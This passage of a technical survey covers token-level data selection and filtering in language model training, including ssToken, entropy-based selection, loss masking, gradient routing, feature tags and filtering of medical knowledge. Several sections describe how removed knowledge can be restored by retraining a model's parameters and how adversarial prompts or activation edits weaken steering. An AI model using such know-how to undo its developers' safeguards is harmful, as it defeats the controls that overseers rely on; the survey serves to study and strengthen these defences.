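The earlier version can be the model before fine-tuning or a running average of its past parameters. The current model takes the reference model's place in the formula, so the score measures how much the model has learned about a token so far, whereas excess loss estimates how much it still has to learn. The method assumes that a token on which the model has improved is probably neither noise nor something it knew from the start. At the beginning of fine-tuning, the current and earlier models are identical, so the loss signal selects tokens almost at random.

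The second signal comes from attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens. At each layer, the model distributes a total weight of one over the tokens it can read. For each token of a response, *ssToken* adds up the weight that falls on the prompt, averaged over the layer's parallel attention components. A token that draws heavily on the prompt is more likely to matter for following the instruction, even if its loss is unremarkable. Deeper layers generally gave better results. The final score is

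$$\gamma \cdot \text{REL}_{\text{norm}}(x_i) + (1-\gamma)\cdot \text{Attn}(x_i),$$

where $\text{REL}_{\text{norm}}$ is the retrospective score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each response, and $\gamma$ is set to 0.5. Either signal alone did better than training on every token, and combining them did better still.

The table gives average scores on ten general benchmarks after fine-tuning on 50,000 examples. Each selection method kept 60% of response tokens, or 80% for the largest model.

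| Model | All tokens | Random tokens | Rho-1 | ssToken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 50.35 | 49.82 | 51.65 | 52.50 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 57.49 | 57.42 | 59.01 | 59.44 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59.73 | 58.72 | 58.49 | 60.48 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 64.50 | 64.62 | 64.80 | 65.84 |

The gains over training on every token range from 0.75 to 2.15 points. For three of the four models, more than half of the gain comes from a single benchmark, TyDiQA, which tests question answering in several languages. Ignoring tokens at random lowered the average score by about one point at most, so these averages are not very sensitive to which tokens a method keeps. Rho-1 helped both LLaMA models but did worse than random selection on the smaller Qwen model. None of these methods saves training time, because the model still processes the ignored tokens as context.

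### Entropy and surprisal in reinforcement learning

Token selection has also spread to reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own answers. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program gives answer $i$ a reward $R_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common algorithm, GRPO, then gives every token in that answer the same credit,

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

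where the mean and standard deviation cover all the answers to that problem. Training makes tokens with positive credit more probable and tokens with negative credit less so. A word ending gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem, so researchers have looked for ways to pick out the tokens that matter.

Two common signals are surprisal and entropy. Surprisal is $-\log p$ for the token that the model chose, the same quantity as the loss. Entropy is the average surprisal over all the tokens it could have chosen,

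$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_{t,v}\log p_{t,v},$$

so it measures the model's uncertainty at a position, whichever token comes next.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, examined more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition problems. Over half had an entropy below 0.01. Entropy was highest at words such as "however", "suppose" and "because", where the reasoning can change direction, and lowest at word endings and fragments of code or formulas. They then trained models on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 11.0 points higher on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 7.7 points higher on the 2024 one than when trained on every token. A 14-billion-parameter model gained about five points on each, and an eight-billion-parameter model did about as well either way. Training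 on the other 80% made results much worse.

The gain did not carry over to smaller models. Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?*, reran entropy selection and found it slightly worse than plain GRPO at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and slightly better at 7 billion. Their own method uses both signals in a "relative surprisal index",

$$\text{RSI}_t = 1 - \frac{\text{surprisal}_t}{H_t},$$

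and keeps tokens with an index between −6 and an upper limit of 0.8 to 0.95, depending on the model. In other words, a token's surprisal must be at least 5% to 20% of the entropy at its position and at most seven times that entropy. Suppose the model chooses a token that it gave a probability of 0.01, for a surprisal of 4.6. If the entropy was 2, the ratio is 2.3 and the token counts. If the model was almost certain of another token and the entropy was only 0.06, the ratio is about 77, and training ignores the token as an unstable outlier.

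This method improved on GRPO by 2.1, 3.3 and 2.2 points at the three model sizes, averaged over AIME and an easier competition, AMC. Nearly all of the gain came from AMC. The gain also depends on the upper limit. Lv and colleagues tested three limits for each model, and their headline figures use the one that scored best on these same benchmarks. The other limits gave gains of 0.1 to 1.1 points. All nine combinations of model and limit did better than GRPO, so the method probably helps, but by less than the headline figures.

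A developer can also change how much tokens count without dropping any. In *STARE*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from becoming too certain during long training runs. Successful answers consist mostly of tokens that already had a high probability under the model, and rewarding these makes the model more certain, until its answers to a problem are nearly all alike. They therefore give extra weight to the least likely tokens in successful answers, and one version also reduces the weight of the least likely tokens in failed answers. They make this adjustment only when average entropy falls below a target. They report average accuracy 4% to 8% higher than competing methods on the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

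*LoopRPT* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) again uses entropy selection for predicting existing text. It trains the model only on the tokens for which the predictions of a slowly updated copy of the model have the highest entropy. For a model with 2.6 billion parameters, accuracy on the hardest tokens rose from 34.5% to 38.1%. The method also changes the training objective and the rule for when the model stops computing, so selection alone may account for only part of the gain.

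### What these labels measure

Researchers judge these methods by how well the trained model performs, because there is no agreed answer to which tokens are "useful". A labeller for medical text can be scored on its catch rate and precision, since people can, in principle, agree on which tokens are medical. Most of the labels also depend on how a token compares with other tokens. Rho-1, when set to select 60% of tokens, leaves the other 40% of every batch out of the loss, however good the text is.

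A token can be useful for a target subject and still be dangerous. If a developer trained the reference model on a chemistry collection, the steps for making a nerve agent could get a high excess loss, because they are learnable chemistry that the model being trained doesn't yet know, and Rho-1 would select them for training. A developer could try to reverse the method by training the reference model on dangerous text and ignoring the tokens with high scores. They would need a collection of such text, and the method could also flag harmless tokens typical of it, such as the standard phrases of a laboratory protocol. Lin and colleagues suggest a milder variant, in which the reference model is trained to emphasise helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, but they didn't test it.

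Whether a method selects private information for training can depend on which two models it compares. Neither the reference model nor the model in training can predict a phone number it has never seen, so the excess loss of the digits should be small and Rho-1 would tend not to select them. If the model begins to memorise the number, its loss on the digits falls below its earlier loss. This raises the retrospective score in *ssToken*, which would then be more likely to select the digits for training, although a similar likelihood ratio can be used to find memorised tokens and remove them.

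When the reference model is trained on a curated collection, the labels also depend on what the developer included. For their general run, Lin and colleagues trained the reference model on 1.9 billion tokens from open datasets, including instructions and responses for training assistants. Such a model may be bad at predicting dialect or unusual styles of writing, and a high reference loss lowers a token's score whether the token is part of gibberish or of good writing of a kind missing from the collection. In their mathematics runs, the loss on unselected tokens rose significantly. They saw no harmful effects such as bias, but suggested training future reference models on a broader range of text.

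## What training does with a flagged token

Once a labeller has flagged a token, the developer must decide how training treats it. The simplest options are to ignore the token, hide it or give it less weight. The developer can also let the model learn from the token but confine that learning to a part of the network they can delete later, or tag the text so they can steer the model after training.

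### Masking, removal and downweighting

The three simplest choices are all versions of the weighted loss, with one addition for the text that the model reads:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid \tilde{x}_{<i}), \qquad 0 \le w_i \le 1.$$

As before, $w_i$ is the weight on the loss of token $i$. The symbol $\tilde{x}_{<i}$ is the text the model receives before token $i$, which may differ from the original text.

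An invented example is the sentence "Ana takes warfarin, so she avoids spinach", with each word treated as one token. Warfarin is a drug that prevents blood clots, and spinach contains a vitamin that counteracts it. A labeller might flag only "warfarin", because no other word is distinctively medical.

| Option | Weight on "warfarin" | What the model reads before "spinach" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | Ana takes warfarin, so she avoids |
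| Loss masking | 0 | Ana takes warfarin, so she avoids |
| Token removal | 0 | Ana takes (placeholder), so she avoids |
| Downweighting | 0.25, for example | Ana takes warfarin, so she avoids |

Ordinary training teaches the model that "warfarin" can follow "takes", and that someone on warfarin may avoid spinach. With loss masking, the model doesn't learn to write "warfarin" after "takes", but it still learns the link between warfarin and spinach. With token removal, it learns only that people who take something may avoid spinach.

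Downweighting leaves the link to spinach intact and weakens the rest. If the model gave "warfarin" a probability of 0.0025, the loss is about 6. A weight of 0.25 reduces that to 1.5 and shrinks the push on the model's parameters to a quarter. The model still learns, but more slowly, since four mentions at that weight push about as hard as one at full weight. Downweighting therefore suits uncertain labels better than dangerous subjects. A developer could set each weight to one minus the labeller's estimated probability that the token is unwanted. Negative weights would train the model to get worse at predicting a token, as Glarou and Jaggi did with medical text.

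A weight of 0 also makes the loss a less reliable measure of what a model has learned. At every position that still counts, training raises the probability of the correct token and lowers that of every other token. If "warfarin" is never the correct token at these positions, the model learns to give it almost no probability, and its loss on medical text rises even if it has learned what the drug does. Rathi and Radford note that this makes loss masking look more effective when measured by loss, and they also tested their largest models with exam questions and free-form answers.

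### Coherent context and leakage

With loss masking, flagged tokens stay in the text the model reads, so it can use the full context to predict harmless words. But the model also learns about the flagged tokens this way. When it predicts "spinach" badly, training adjusts everything that contributed to the prediction, including the activations at "warfarin" and the numbers the model stores for that word. The model therefore learns to represent "warfarin" in whatever way best predicts the text that follows, even though it is never trained to write the word.

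Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, use this effect deliberately, aiming for a model that recognises toxic language but doesn't write it. They continued training OLMo 1B, an open model with one billion parameters, on about four billion tokens, 5% of which came from toxic Reddit documents. A classifier scored each sentence for toxicity, and they masked the loss on every sentence it did not rate as clearly harmless.

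The masked model wrote much less toxic text than a model trained normally on the same documents, yet linear probes on its activations were better at separating toxic comments from harmless ones. Probes on a third model, trained only on the harmless Reddit sentences, showed no such improvement. The masked model must have learned about toxicity from sentences it read but never had to predict. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues masked the names of invented entities, and the models could answer questions about the entities without producing their names.

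Under loss masking, a model can still learn from flagged tokens as context for predicting later ones. A developer who wants a content moderator uses loss masking for this reason, but the same effect lets some medical knowledge into a model meant to exclude it. The effect should matter less for private details such as phone numbers, because the text after a phone number seldom depends on the digits.

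Token removal replaces flagged tokens with placeholders, so the model never sees them, but it also loses context for the remaining words. In the example, the model has to predict "spinach" without knowing why Ana avoids it. On a mostly medical page, the remaining words may be surrounded by placeholders, and the model may learn very little from them. The placeholders also show where the flagged text was and how many tokens it contained. Even so, Rathi and Radford found that removal was more robust than masking when they retrained the filtered models on medicine.

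With either method, unwanted tokens that the labeller misses still train the model at full weight. Gradient routing is an attempt to deal with them.

### Gradient routing

Training computes a gradient for each parameter, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the loss. In the formula above, a token's weight applies to the whole network. Gradient routing gives each token a separate weight for each part of the network. The gradient for part $k$, with parameters $\theta_k$, becomes

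$$g_k = \sum_{i=1}^{T} w_{i,k}\, \nabla_{\theta_k}\, \ell_i(\theta).$$

For a flagged token, the weight is 1 in a small part of the network set aside for the unwanted subject and 0 everywhere else. After training, the developer deletes that part by setting its parameters to zero.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024). In one experiment they added extra neurons to a model with 28 million parameters and trained it on children's stories. They treated any story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland as unwanted, and routed selected tokens in those stories to the extra neurons. They then deleted these neurons and briefly trained the model on the other stories to repair the damage.

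Routing a few tokens also seems to move related knowledge, whereas a method that affected only labelled tokens would give the same result as masking them. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters and routed a single token, "California", to one of the numbers that the model passes from layer to layer. The vocabulary tokens most closely aligned with that number were variants of "California", followed by "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas", "Florida" and "Arizona", which they had not routed.

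They call this effect absorption. Their proposed explanation is that training on labelled examples creates features in the removable part that are useful for the whole subject. These features also become active on similar text without labels and improve the model's predictions there, so the rest of the network has fewer errors to learn from.

The loss function makes the last step plausible. Training pushes up the score of the correct token with a strength of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. If the removable part raises the probability of "virus" in an unlabelled sentence from 0.01 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.1, so the rest of the network receives about a tenth of the training signal it would otherwise have received.

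Absorption can only work if the removable part is active on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, which has separate modules for wanted and unwanted text and activates only one at a time. When some of the forest stories had no label, the module for wanted text learned from them, and deleting the other module no longer removed the model's knowledge of forests.

Deletion can also do a lot of damage. In a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine". Deleting the removable part raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary web text and by 1.69 on virology text. They then trained the model for 32 steps on web text to repair it, and retrained it on two virology documents to see how easily the subject came back. The loss remained above its original level, by 0.18 on virology and 0.03 on web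 text. The virology figure barely changed when they left out the 20 routed tokens, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

### How well routing tolerates wrong labels

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed how the routing works. The original version blocks gradients at chosen activations, which also disturbs the learning of earlier layers and still lets some shared parameters learn from flagged text. Shilov and colleagues compute all gradients normally and then zero those of the parameters that flagged text must not change. They sort the training data into three groups:

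| Data | How the model processes it | What it updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | With the whole network | Only the removable part |
| Confidently labelled as harmless | With the removable part switched off | Only the rest of the network |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | With the whole network | Everything |

Processing harmless text with the removable part switched off prepares the model for its deletion.

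To test the method with known labelling errors, they trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled and measured leakage, which is the amount of Spanish text an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss on Spanish, divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish text. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000, a leakage of 0.7%. Data filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because every missed token trains the model normally.

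In the largest model Shilov and colleagues used for this test, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more. They also varied the share of English stories wrongly labelled as Spanish. Routing removed more Spanish than filtering at almost every combination of errors, and filtering matched routing only when the labeller missed no Spanish. But routing usually left the model somewhat worse at English.

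They also looked for direct evidence of absorption by measuring how strongly unlabelled text changed each part of a trained model. Spanish text changed the removable part much more than English text did, as absorption predicts, but both languages changed the rest of the network by similar amounts. They suggest that the direction of these updates matters as well as their size, but did not test this. The measurements also came from a model trained with perfect labels. The evidence that leakage is low is therefore stronger than the evidence that absorption is the reason.

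Spanish is easy to separate from English because the two languages share few words. Shilov and colleagues also tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, using labels from Wikipedia's own article classifier. At any given loss on general topics, routing left the model worse at biology than filtering did, even when the filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. On general topics, the routed model did as well as an ordinary model trained with about 5% less compute. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, it did as well as one trained with 38% less. The equivalent reduction on those three subjects was 7% when the filter removed only biology articles and 67% when it removed all four subjects.

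*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the approach to several subjects and much larger models, with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, adds one removable module each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on one of these subjects always updates that subject's module, and updates the shared network with a set probability, one half in the main experiment. On average, this has much the same effect as giving the text a weight of one half in the shared network. A higher probability makes the model better at the subject while the module is attached, but the model also retains more knowledge of it after the developer switches the module off.

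Success is measured by how much of an ordinary model's training would be enough to reach the same loss on the unwanted subjects, so a lower percentage is better. When all the data had correct labels, GRAM performed about as well as filtering. When half had no label, the GRAM models on average predicted the unwanted subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training, compared with 85% for filtering. GRAM tolerated missing labels better, but 60% is still high. Some of that figure probably reflects general language skills that help with any subject, which is one reason it looks so much worse than the leakage figures for Spanish.

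These later tests used labels for whole stories, articles or batches. Only Cloud and colleagues routed individual tokens, and they did so regardless of the neighbouring words. Token labels would be awkward for the later methods, because training normally adds up the gradients from all tokens in a batch before updating the parameters. To zero some parameters' gradients for only some tokens, a developer would have to process those tokens' losses separately. Nobody has yet shown that routing with token labels tolerates errors as well as these results suggest.

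### Tagging text for later control

Conditional pretraining keeps every token at full weight and adds a description of the text to the model's input. Earlier versions used a few tags, such as "good" and "bad". *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced these with hundreds of tags made from a model's internal features.

One method divides the training documents into segments of 128 tokens and runs each through Gemma 3 4B and a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features. A feature counts as present if it is active at any token in the segment. The method discards features that are too rare, too common or hard to interpret, and groups the rest by meaning, which leaves 844 tags covering 7,208 features. For each segment, the model being trained receives some tags as positive (the feature is present) and some as negative (the feature is absent).

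A separate network, the encoder, reads the tags. The part of the model that writes text can draw on the encoder, but text cannot change what the encoder computes. This separation matters because an ordinary model has to infer from the text so far what kind of text should come next. If $f$ is the kind of text, its prediction amounts to

$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = \sum_{f} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, f)\; p(f \mid x_{<i}).$$

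Anyone who writes part of the context can change the last term, and therefore the model's behaviour. When the tags supply $f$, the model predicts $p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, f)$ without having to guess $f$. Castillo and colleagues also spliced together passages from different documents during training, which made the preceding text less informative and the tags more useful. In normal use no one supplies the tags, so the model also learns to predict them for the next segment. A developer steers the model by overriding these predictions.

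Mancelle-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, followed the steering about as strongly as similar-sized models followed written instructions. Those models had trained on at least 20 times as much text and gave better answers overall. Under adversarial prompts meant to undo the steering, Mancelle-3B kept most of it, while the models steered by instructions lost most of theirs. A smaller version also did better than a conventional model of the same size trained on the same data, which suggests that the design itself is responsible.

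The attacks tried to remove a topic or style that the steering had added, so they don't show whether negative tags could stop a model from using dangerous knowledge when someone is trying to extract it. Castillo and colleagues also found that attacks that wrote directly into the model's activations weakened the steering about as much as they weakened other methods. Labelling took only 5% to 10% of the total compute because the model trained on the same text almost ten times. For a single pass over the same amount of text, Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling would take about half as much compute as the training itself.

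### Labelling errors and reversibility

The options differ in how they respond to labelling errors, and in what a developer can still change once training is over.

| Option | If the labeller misses an unwanted token | If it flags a harmless token | What the developer can do after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss masking | The model learns from it normally | The model learns about it only from context | Add the subject by training on it |
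| Token removal | The model learns from it normally | The model loses the token and the context it gave | Add the subject by training on it |
| Downweighting | The model learns from it normally | The model learns it more slowly | Train further on the subject |
| Gradient routing | Much of the learning may still go to the removable part | Deletion may remove useful knowledge | Keep the removable part or delete it |
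| Feature tags | The model learns it, but the tag controls it less well | The tag becomes less precise | Change the steering at each use |

Routing depends least on the labeller catching most of the relevant tokens, but the tests of this removed labels at random, so the remaining labels still covered the whole subject. A real labeller is more likely to miss one topic consistently. "Oregon" was absorbed along with "California" despite having no label, which suggests that absorption can reach neighbouring topics, though how far is unknown.

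With masking and removal, the developer must decide what to filter before training begins. They can teach the model a filtered subject later, which Rathi and Radford expect to be reasonably efficient for a developer but still expensive for an attacker. Removing knowledge that the labeller missed is much harder, because by then it is spread throughout the network.

With routing, one training run can provide both a full model for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else, but the full model may be weak in the routed subject. In the version that Shilov and colleagues used for their main results, the model before deletion was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute. Looser routing reduced that figure to 30%, but deletion then removed slightly less biology than filtering did. Roland and colleagues could restore a subject to its normal level by switching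 its module back on. They don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation.

A developer can delete a routed module before publishing a model's parameters, so that users never receive it. Tagging doesn't allow this, because the knowledge from tagged tokens remains in the same parameters as everything else.

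## How well token filtering removes unwanted knowledge

To test how well filtering removes medical knowledge, Rathi and Radford trained a series of models, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, in each of four ways: on unfiltered text, on text without medical documents, with the loss masked on medical tokens, and with medical tokens removed. Of the knowledge the models were meant to retain, biology was the closest to medicine, so any harm from imprecise filtering should show up there first.

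All the training text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. In early experiments on a broader sample of the web, even models with 1.8 billion parameters did poorly on medical tests, so a filter would have had little knowledge to remove. The researchers labelled tokens with their final probe and documents with a similar classifier, and set each threshold to maximise F1.

### Compute slowdown

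The simplest sign of lost knowledge is a higher loss on text about the subject. Rathi and Radford measured loss on medical articles from PubMed, biology papers from bioRxiv, and papers on other subjects from arXiv and PhilPapers. A rise in loss is hard to interpret by itself, so they converted it into a compute slowdown, which compares the compute spent on the filtered model with the compute that an unfiltered model would need to do equally well:

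$$S = \frac{C_f}{C_b}, \qquad \text{where } L_b(C_b) = L_f(C_f).$$

Here $C_f$ is the compute used to train the filtered model, $L_f$ is its loss, and $C_b$ is the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. To find $C_b$, the researchers plotted the unfiltered models' loss, $L_b$, against compute on logarithmic axes. Loss falls roughly as a power of compute, $L_b \propto C_b^{-\alpha}$, so the points lie close to a straight line, and the researchers read off the compute at which that line reaches $L_f$.

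For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, token removal caused a slowdown of over 7000× on medical text, compared with around 30× for document filtering. A 7000× slowdown means that the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7000 of the compute.

The two methods differ less in loss than these ratios suggest. If $\alpha$ were 0.1 (an invented value), a 30× slowdown would mean a loss 1.4 times that of an unfiltered model of the same size, and a 7000× slowdown would mean a loss 2.4 times that of the unfiltered model.

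The larger figure, 7000×, also seems to depend on an extrapolation. In training runs of this kind, the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grows with roughly the square of model size. By that rule, the smallest model in the series took about 1/900 as much compute as the largest. A 7000× slowdown would then mean that the largest model trained with tokens removed predicted medical text worse than the smallest unfiltered one, and that the line had to extend below the smallest model to give a figure. Part of the slowdown also comes from the near-zero probability that filtered models assign to medical words, regardless of what else they have learned about those words.

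Filtering became more effective as the models grew. Medical loss still fell with compute in the filtered series, but with a smaller exponent. If the unfiltered loss is $aC^{-\alpha}$ and the filtered loss is $bC^{-\beta}$, setting the two equal gives

$$S = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha} C_f^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}.$$

Because $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the slowdown rises with compute. Unfiltered models keep getting better at medicine as they grow, but filtering leaves larger models little medical content to learn from. Roland and colleagues found the same trend in models of up to five billion parameters, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026).

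The trend could still reverse in larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, and they call for tests above seven billion parameters.

They also found that filtering has to start early. In models of up to 521 million parameters, they began loss masking at different points in training, and the slowdown shrank sharply the later they started. A developer therefore can't save much on labelling by filtering only the last part of the training text.

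### Tokens and documents at the same cost to biology

A filter can always remove more medicine if the developer lowers its threshold, so comparing two filters at one threshold each doesn't show which is better. Rathi and Radford trained a set of 521-million-parameter models with each method, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and plotted medical loss against biology loss. At any medical loss, the token-filtered models had a lower biology loss. This is the most direct evidence for filtering tokens, because it compares the two methods when they have removed medicine equally well.

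The test may favour token filtering, however. After removing off-topic documents from the test sets, the researchers used their autoencoder method to remove off-topic tokens. The medical loss covers only tokens that the autoencoder labels as medical, and the biology loss covers only those that it doesn't. The token labeller was trained on labels made by the same method, while the document classifier was trained on a language model's judgments. If the autoencoder mislabelled some biology terms as medical, the token filter would tend to remove them from training, but the biology loss would not show the harm because those terms would also be missing from the test.

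### Exams and free answers

Exam questions avoid both problems because they come from outside the labelling pipeline and don't depend on how likely a model is to write medical words. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on about 122,000 general multiple-choice questions to teach them the format. They then tested the models on MedMCQA, from Indian medical entrance exams, MedQA-USMLE, which follows the US medical licensing exam, and the medical parts of MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions.

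The filtered models scored near chance on MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE. Token filtering lowered scores more than document filtering on MedQA-USMLE and the medical MMLU questions. It also slightly lowered biology scores but had no effect on other sciences or non-scientific subjects. Outside medicine, the two methods gave equivalent results.

The two methods differ much less in exam scores than in their slowdowns of 7000× and 30×. One reason is that exam scores can't fall much below chance, so two models can both score near chance even if one knows less than the other. Another is that the models had little knowledge for the exams to detect, even without filtering. Rathi and Radford's smaller unfiltered models scored too low for the exams to measure any effect of filtering, so the exam results come from a single model size that was only just good enough to test.

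To test the models without such a floor, they trained the largest ones to chat and asked them questions from HealthSearchQA, a set of common medical search queries. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer was relevant, coherent and correct. The paper's figures for token filtering differ. According to the main text, the filtered model's answers were ten times less likely to be correct and four times less likely to be relevant or coherent than the unfiltered model's. The chart caption gives a factor of up to 20 for correctness and three for the other two. Document filtering had a smaller effect. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, all the models did about equally well.

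Filtered models still used medical words that appeared in the question, but almost never correctly. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria and then kept repeating "bacteria". Another gave a fluent but false answer that linked dry lips to cancer and heart disease.

### Training a filtered model to refuse

A model that knows too little medicine to help with anything dangerous can still mislead people by inventing answers, so a developer would also want it to decline medical questions. Earlier research on toxic language suggested that filtering might make this harder to teach, because models that had seen less toxic text were worse at recognising it and so harder to train to respond to it properly.

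Rathi and Radford trained the 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse HealthSearchQA questions in one sentence and to answer Alpaca requests normally. They then tested the models on new questions from both sets and repeated the training with three random seeds.

| Training data | Refusals of medical questions | Refusals of general requests |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tokens removed | About twice the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
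| Loss masking on medical tokens | Slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | Few |
| Medical documents removed | Only slightly more often than general requests | Nearly as often as medical questions |

Their explanation is that refusing medical questions is easier than recognising toxicity. A model trained without medical tokens has never seen many of the words in a medical question, so it only has to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Toxic comments are harder to recognise because the model has seen most of their words in other settings, even if it was trained without toxic pages.

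This would also fit the differences between the methods. A model trained with loss masking has read every medical token as context, so medical words are more familiar to it, and a document-filtered model has seen some of them in pages the filter kept. But part of the document-filtered model's problem may be in writing refusals. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to produce a single refusal marker instead of a sentence, it seldom refused general requests and was only slightly behind the unfiltered model.

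Refusals based on unfamiliarity are also imprecise. They could help a developer block a whole subject, but not treat first aid differently from advice on drug doses, because a filtered model is poor at telling one part of medicine from another. The tests used ordinary questions, so they don't show how well the refusals would work against someone trying to get around them.

### The cost of restoring medical knowledge

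Anyone who has a model's parameters can teach it the missing subject by training it on enough relevant text. Filtering can therefore make relearning harder but can't prevent it. Rathi and Radford measured this difficulty as the amount of medical text each model needed before its loss on PubMed articles matched that of the unfiltered model.

They compared filtering with RMU, a method for making an already trained model forget a subject. RMU pushes the model's activations on unwanted text towards a random pattern while limiting changes to its activations on other text. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering took 1.5 times as much text to reverse as RMU did, loss masking three times as much, and token removal 13 times as much, which is about nine times as much as document filtering. As the models grew, reversing each method took a smaller share of the original training compute, and this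 share fell fastest for RMU.

Glarou and Jaggi reran token removal in November 2026 as a baseline for their method, DETER. They also used medicine as the forget domain and trained models of up to 1.03 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu. DETER adds suppression to document filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step that makes it worse at predicting some of the filtered-out medical documents. These come from the most medical 5% of the corpus by token count.

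The table gives their results for the largest models. The first three columns of numbers show the change in loss compared with an unfiltered model of the same size. For the questions, the loss is on the text of the correct answer. A good filter raises the loss a lot on medicine and little on everything else.

| Method | General web text | Biology questions | Medical questions | Text needed to restore PubMed loss (millions of tokens) | Relative to document filtering |
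|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 | 1.00× |
| Token removal | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 | 2.16× |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 | 1.47× |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 | 20.36× |

Reversing token removal took 2.16 times as much text as reversing document filtering, but token removal also did more than twice as much harm to biology. This is consistent with Rathi and Radford's finding that token filtering does less harm to biology for the same effect on medicine, because the two filters in the table have different effects on medicine. Both remove 20% of the corpus, but some of what the document filter removes is harmless words on medical pages. The token filter removes only the tokens that its labeller rates as most medical, so it removes more medicine and probably more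 borderline biology.

One way to allow for this is to divide the change on biology questions by the change on medical questions. The ratio is 0.33 for token removal and 0.35 for document filtering, so both methods harmed biology about equally for each unit of effect on medicine. Token removal had almost no advantage by this measure at the three smaller sizes either. The ratio is only approximate, because neither loss necessarily rises linearly as a filter becomes stricter. A proper comparison would test several thresholds for each method at this size and score them on outside questions. Still, the ratio gives some reason to suspect that Rathi and Radford's biology test made token filtering look more precise than it is.

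The two teams also disagree on how much harder token removal is to reverse than document filtering. Rathi and Radford found a factor of about nine, and Glarou and Jaggi about two. Model size may explain part of the gap. Glarou and Jaggi's factor rose with size, from 1.26 at 113 million parameters to about 1.5 at 224 and 521 million and 2.16 at 1.03 billion, while Rathi and Radford's figure comes from a model with 1.8 billion. The teams also used different labellers, thresholds and training algorithms, and Glarou and Jaggi trained only one model for each setting.

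Suppression made a much larger difference than the choice between tokens and documents. Reversing it took about three times as much training as reversing document filtering in the smallest model and 20 times as much in the largest. But it also harmed biology about twice as much as document filtering alone in the smallest model and a third more in the largest. Suppression was less effective on medical questions than on PubMed text. Glarou and Jaggi continued training their two largest models on medical text well past the point where their PubMed loss had recovered. By the end, the suppressed model was still worse at medical questions than the document-filtered one, but no worse than the token-filtered one. Combining suppression with token filtering might give the benefits of both, but they haven't tested it.

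Those results also show that a model can recover on PubMed loss without recovering all its medical knowledge. Some of the early recovery probably comes from learning to expect medical words again or picking up the style of journal articles. The amounts in the table are therefore better for comparing methods than for estimating how long it would take to rebuild a competent medical model.

The document-filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens, and the suppressed one only about 2 million, or 0.01% of the text it had originally trained on. In Glarou and Jaggi's comparison, every method had lost its effect on PubMed text by the end of the further training.

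### Filtering documents about weapons

Medicine is a stand-in for dangerous subjects, for which the evidence comes from document filtering. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed documents with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained models from scratch on the rest (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). They drew the filtered text from a larger pool so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of examples.

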